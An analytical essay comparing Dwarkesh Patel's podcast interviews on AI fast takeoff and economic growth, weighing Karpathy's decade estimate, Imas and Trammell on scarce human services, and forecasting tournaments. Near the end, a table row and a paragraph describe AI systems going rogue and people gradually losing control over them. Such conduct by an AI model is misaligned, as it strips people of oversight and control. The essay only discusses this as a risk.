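Patel's listeners heard two long arguments for a fast takeoff before they heard Cowen dispute it. In 2023 Shulman argued that once AI does the research, every gain in computing adds researchers and brings the next gain sooner. In 2024 Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner, who wrote in an essay quoted by Moll and Imas that growth could be 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. In April 2025 Alexander and Kokotajlo forecast that AI would make algorithmic research five times as fast in early 2027.

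| Released | Guests | Length | Expect a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Carl Shulman | 2 h 44 min, the first of two parts | Yes |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | about 4½ hours | Yes |
| January 2025 | Tyler Cowen | about 1 hour | No |
| April 2025 | Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 h 4 min | Yes |
| April 2025 | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | just over 3 hours | No, but explosive growth later |
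| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | nearly 2½ hours | No |
| June 2026 | Alex Imas and Phil Trammell | a little over 1 hour | Talked mostly about who would gain |

The list leaves out some guests, such as Amodei, who told Patel that AGI is only a few years away.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that AI agents would need about ten years of work before a company could employ one like an intern. He said they couldn't remember what they were told and used computers badly. When Patel asked why he didn't say one year or fifty, Karpathy said he had watched predictions in the field for about 15 years and the remaining problems felt like a decade's work. His estimate is a judgment with no calculation behind it, unlike Besiroglu's count of missing abilities.

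Karpathy had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, an 8,000-line program that builds a small copy of ChatGPT, and coding agents had barely helped. For example, he had written his own routine to keep eight chips in step during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. They did better with routine code, and with a programming language he knew less well. Patel pointed out that the fast-takeoff story depends on AI doing AI research, which is where Karpathy found the models weakest. Karpathy agreed, and said this was why his timelines were longer.

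That is one programmer's experience with autumn 2025 models. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, though they still often need human help.

The other experience was self-driving. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and Karpathy had a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but driverless cars were still far from finished when he spoke. He calls the reason a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90 percent of the time is the first nine, and reaching 99 percent and then 99.9 percent each takes about the same amount of work as the first. In five years at Tesla, his team achieved two or three nines.

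At that pace, roughly two years for each added nine of reliability, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would need ten years to reach one failure in a million tries. But it would need only two years to reach one in a hundred, and many office workers keep their jobs despite failing more often. Karpathy answers that production software needs something like a car's reliability, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. That seems right for banks and hospitals, but less convincing for work that somebody can easily check before it does harm.

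### Why Karpathy expects growth to stay at 2 percent

Karpathy looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find them. The first iPhone had no App Store, he noted, and its features arrived and spread so slowly that they blended into steady GDP growth. He expects the same of AI, which he sees as a continuation of computing. Compilers, search engines and code editors helped programmers build the next generation of tools, so he thinks the world has been in a slow intelligence explosion for a very long time.

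Patel replied that steady 2 percent growth is recent. By his figures, growth was around 0.02 percent a year 10,000 years ago and 0.2 percent before the Industrial Revolution. At those rates an economy doubles in about 3,500 years and 350 years, compared with 35 years today. Another tenfold increase, to 20 percent, would cut the doubling time to under four years. Patel also thought an AI that could replace a person would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself. He said billions of capable AIs, like smart immigrants, wouldn't wait for somebody to work out how to fit them into the economy.

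Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over many jobs people had done, yet growth didn't change. He thought Patel was assuming a "God in a box" that could suddenly do everything. He expects AI to do some tasks, fail at others and spread gradually. He was unsure how far to trust the old records on the Industrial Revolution, and said he was willing to be convinced either way.

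The last 150 years support Karpathy, but the longer record doesn't, because growth did speed up. Historians estimate that income per person in Britain grew less than 1 percent a year until about 1830. Steady growth also doesn't prove that computers added nothing. In Jones's model ideas get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without computers. Growth can also accelerate when new technology arrives gradually. As Patel said, nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one magical invention.

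Karpathy's numbers also imply some acceleration. He guessed that work people could do from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. If AI did 15 percent of all work for free and the displaced workers moved to other jobs, output would end up 38 percent higher, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Over 30 years, that would add about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth, twice Cowen's figure. Growth would stay at 2 percent only if its other sources weakened by the same amount.

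Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because it denies the premise that AGI has arrived. This is a fair criticism of the title claim that AGI will blend into 2 percent growth. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task, including physical ones, at least as well as a person. But he described to Patel the long period before such a system exists, and slow growth during that period is much easier to defend.

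### What stays scarce, according to Imas and Trammell

Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, and Trammell heads economics at Epoch AI. Neither is a sceptic in the way Cowen and Karpathy are. Imas and Moll argued in writing for growth of 4 to 5 percent, but on the podcast Patel mainly asked Imas and Trammell who would earn the money in a highly automated economy. Trammell guessed that if AI could automate enough jobs to cause a political crisis, the economy would also be growing very fast.

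Their answers still matter for growth, because anything that stays scarce and in demand can slow the rest of the economy, as the concert seat did in the cost disease example. Imas's candidate is the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He thinks a doctor is a better example than a ballet dancer. A machine could take over the doctor's paperwork and phone calls, but patients would pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

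Imas's evidence includes an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people offered much more if they learned that a person had made it than if they learned that an AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human print dropped a lot and offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that buyers wanted a connection with the artist, which a mass-produced print didn't give them.

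The result could also mean that people pay for rarity and see only human work as rare. Either way, a print is a small luxury, so the experiment can't show how much people would pay for a human accountant. Imas said nobody has the data to tell which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to ask consumers directly what they would pay for a service with and without a person in each part of it.

Patel objected that money would flow out of this human economy. People would buy both coffee from human baristas and machine-made goods, but machines wouldn't buy the coffee, so the human share of the economy would keep shrinking.

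Trammell reached a similar conclusion by imagining an economist in Mongolia centuries ago. The economist sees horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, and is told that machines will one day make everything except the songs. He predicts that people will soon have all the yogurt they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors kept creating new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell thinks the same will most likely happen with AI.

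The two views imply very different growth. Suppose output of machine-made goods grows 30 percent a year, the quantity of human services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Share of spending on human services at the start | Average growth, years 1–10 | Average growth, years 11–20 | Highest output can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 percent a year | 5 percent a year | 10 times today's |
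| 25 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 6 percent | 0.7 percent | 2 times |

A small relational sector therefore allows a decade of very fast growth and then ends it. The fast growth would last longer if people who lost other jobs moved into relational work, or if, as Trammell expects, new machine-made goods kept people from tiring of what machines make. The table also shows why the sector's size matters so much. Today's statistics don't measure that size, because they record what a doctor charges without separating what patients pay for her company from what they pay for her knowledge.

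Trammell added that even if the number of robots exploded, GDP might grow far less, because it counts goods at their prices. If every robot could build a hundred more within a year while the number of dancers stayed the same, robots would become very cheap relative to dancing.

He also said that after two centuries of machines, firms have never fully automated the production of any good, if one counts the people who made the machines. Across the whole supply chain, capital earns only about half of the income from American computers and electronics. He expects AI and robots to change this by running some supply chains without human work, which Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth requires.

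Patel asked whether demand for human services would matter if a few rich people wanted only to grow their capital. Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares instead of spending it, and a person who never tires of building data centres will save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas answered that tycoons eventually die, and that they have usually ended up building libraries. Trammell took the possibility more seriously. He thought such people had always existed, but their heirs had squandered the money or their foundations had given it away.

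### Patel's part in the arguments

Patel argued for faster growth in his interviews with both Cowen and Karpathy. He asked Cowen what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who thought bottlenecks would always prevent 2 percent growth. Cowen said he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time. Growth did eventually reach 2 percent, but more than 3,500 years later.

Patel argued the skeptical side with guests who expected a fast takeoff. He suggested to Alexander and Kokotajlo that every step since 2021 had been harder than the strongest optimists expected, and asked why models that had read nearly everything hadn't connected two facts into a discovery. Alexander replied that forecasters had usually underestimated the pace of progress. On Metaculus, the predicted date of AGI had moved from about 2050 to 2030 in five years. Patel introduced that episode by saying he "came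 in skeptical", and told his guests that he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing.

Patel promised to press Erdil and Besiroglu from both sides, first arguing that their view wasn't aggressive enough and then that it was crazy. Erdil said Patel would probably find the second part difficult. Patel did raise slow sectors, the O-ring model and regulation, but after regulation he asked the guests what else he should challenge them on. He also quickly conceded their point about people in automated firms, which Cowen might not have done.

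In his notes for the episode, Patel calls it "a totally different scenario" from his interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo, and discloses that he is an angel investor in Mechanize. He had already written an essay with the guests about fully automated firms, and Erdil had tutored him in twentieth-century history for his interviews with the historian Sarah Paine. He has since written an essay with Trammell.

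The investment gave Patel a reason to like the forecast of an enormous market for automated work. He challenged his guests' late date for AGI harder than their growth forecast, but he had argued for fast growth with Cowen months earlier, so the investment probably didn't change what he asked. His notes list Scale, which sells training data to AI companies, as a sponsor of both April 2025 episodes, so sponsorship doesn't explain any difference between them. By December 2025 he was making the case himself, in an essay on AI progress with a section titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse).

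The larger weakness is that the two camps never appeared together on the show. Patel relayed their arguments from one interview to the next and sometimes altered them, as he did with Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers when Kokotajlo wasn't there to correct him.

### Which claims the sceptics answered

| Claim by the fast-takeoff guests | Who disputed it | Who accepted some of it |
|---|---|---|
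| Human-level AI arrives around 2027 | Erdil, Besiroglu, Karpathy | Cowen, who expected models to beat expert economists soon |
| AI research speeds itself up sharply | Erdil and Besiroglu in detail, Karpathy from experience | Besiroglu, if AGI did come by 2027 |
| AI that replaces workers brings explosive growth | Cowen, Karpathy | Erdil, Besiroglu and, in part, Trammell |
| Robots build more robots within months | Nobody in detail | Erdil, who found robot factories more plausible than a software-only explosion |
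| AI may take control from people | Erdil and Besiroglu | Karpathy, who expects a gradual loss of control |

The sceptics were strongest on the speed-up of AI research. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about scarce chips challenges a central part of Kokotajlo's forecast. Their count of the abilities AI still lacks is less relevant, because Alexander told Patel that the scenario needs only coding ability at first. He expects the resulting faster research to supply the other abilities.

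The two sides also shared more evidence than the contrast between the episodes suggests. Shulman cited Epoch AI's estimates and Besiroglu's research on how fast AI models improve, and he warned that other inputs could eventually become a bottleneck.

The claim about robots got the least scrutiny, although it matters a lot for growth. Besiroglu's doubling estimate covered only chips. Cowen wasn't asked about robots when he discussed growth, and Karpathy said only that AI would take over physical work some time after digital work. Nobody on the show went through how long a factory takes to build, which parts a robot needs or who makes them.

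Karpathy is closer to the fast-takeoff guests on control than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. He imagines many competing AI systems that act for different people and grow more independent, with some going rogue and others fighting them. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually lose both their understanding of events and their control over them, and that this requires neither a fast takeoff nor a single superintelligence.

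### Running times and audiences

Erdil and Besiroglu's episode was almost exactly as long as Alexander and Kokotajlo's, but the two were less balanced than their lengths suggest, because Erdil and Besiroglu spent much of their time arguing for explosive growth. Cowen talked about growth for 15 minutes and about the slow spread of innovations for another five. Karpathy and Patel argued about the 2 percent figure for around ten minutes. In total, guests who believed that growth would stay ordinary had about half an hour to make their case. Shulman alone talked with Patel for eight hours, though on many subjects.

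The audience figures are much weaker. A copy of the AI 2027 episode's YouTube page on the note-taking site Glasp shows 333,200 views. That leaves out people who listened on Spotify or Apple Podcasts, and it can't be compared with the other episodes without their view counts at a similar age. The AI 2027 scenario also had a large audience outside the podcast. 80,000 Hours says that around a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and that video adaptations have drawn millions of views.

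The sceptics also reached people outside the podcast. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy's interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" and that Patel had more than a million YouTube followers. The article opened with Karpathy's predicted date for AGI and his complaint that companies exaggerate what agents can do. These numbers don't show whether anybody finished an episode, heard both sides or changed their mind.

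### Whether such exchanges change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested that last question under better conditions than a podcast can offer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by the sceptic who debated Besiroglu in the magazine in 2023, describes the results. In 2022 the institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. It asked them how likely it was that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. The median answer was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts.

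The participants then explained their reasoning and read each other's arguments. They could earn rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand the other side. By the end, the superforecasters' estimate had dropped to 2.5 percent, while the experts' was still 25 percent.

This is odd if both groups were learning from the same arguments. Going from 5 to 2.5 percent roughly halves the odds, so an expert who found the arguments equally strong would have gone from 25 percent to about 14. The superforecasters may have mainly persuaded one another, or the experts may have heard nothing new.

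The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to their opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge. Patel's longest conversation with a sceptic lasted three hours, and he didn't ask the guests to summarise Alexander and Kokotajlo's case.

According to the Asterisk essay, the arguments are weak evidence, so people sensibly stay close to the beliefs they started with. It cites Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth passes 20 percent under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. A reader who already trusts one set of assumptions learns little from seeing the other. Patel's record fits this, since he changed his mind three or four times in a few weeks, which he wouldn't have done if a strong argument had settled the matter for him.

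The split may also be narrower than the tournament suggests, since every group in the institute's 2026 survey had the same typical forecast for American growth, 2.5 percent. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The two results don't conflict, because a person can expect 2.5 percent growth in most years and still give a 25 percent chance to one extraordinary year before 2100. The groups disagree mostly about unlikely outcomes, which a few years of ordinary growth can't rule out.

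There is better evidence so far on the forecasters' views of AI than on their views of growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about what AI will be able to do, and it counts against Karpathy's forecast of a decade and Erdil's of 2045. It counts much less against Cowen, who expected very capable AI alongside ordinary growth.
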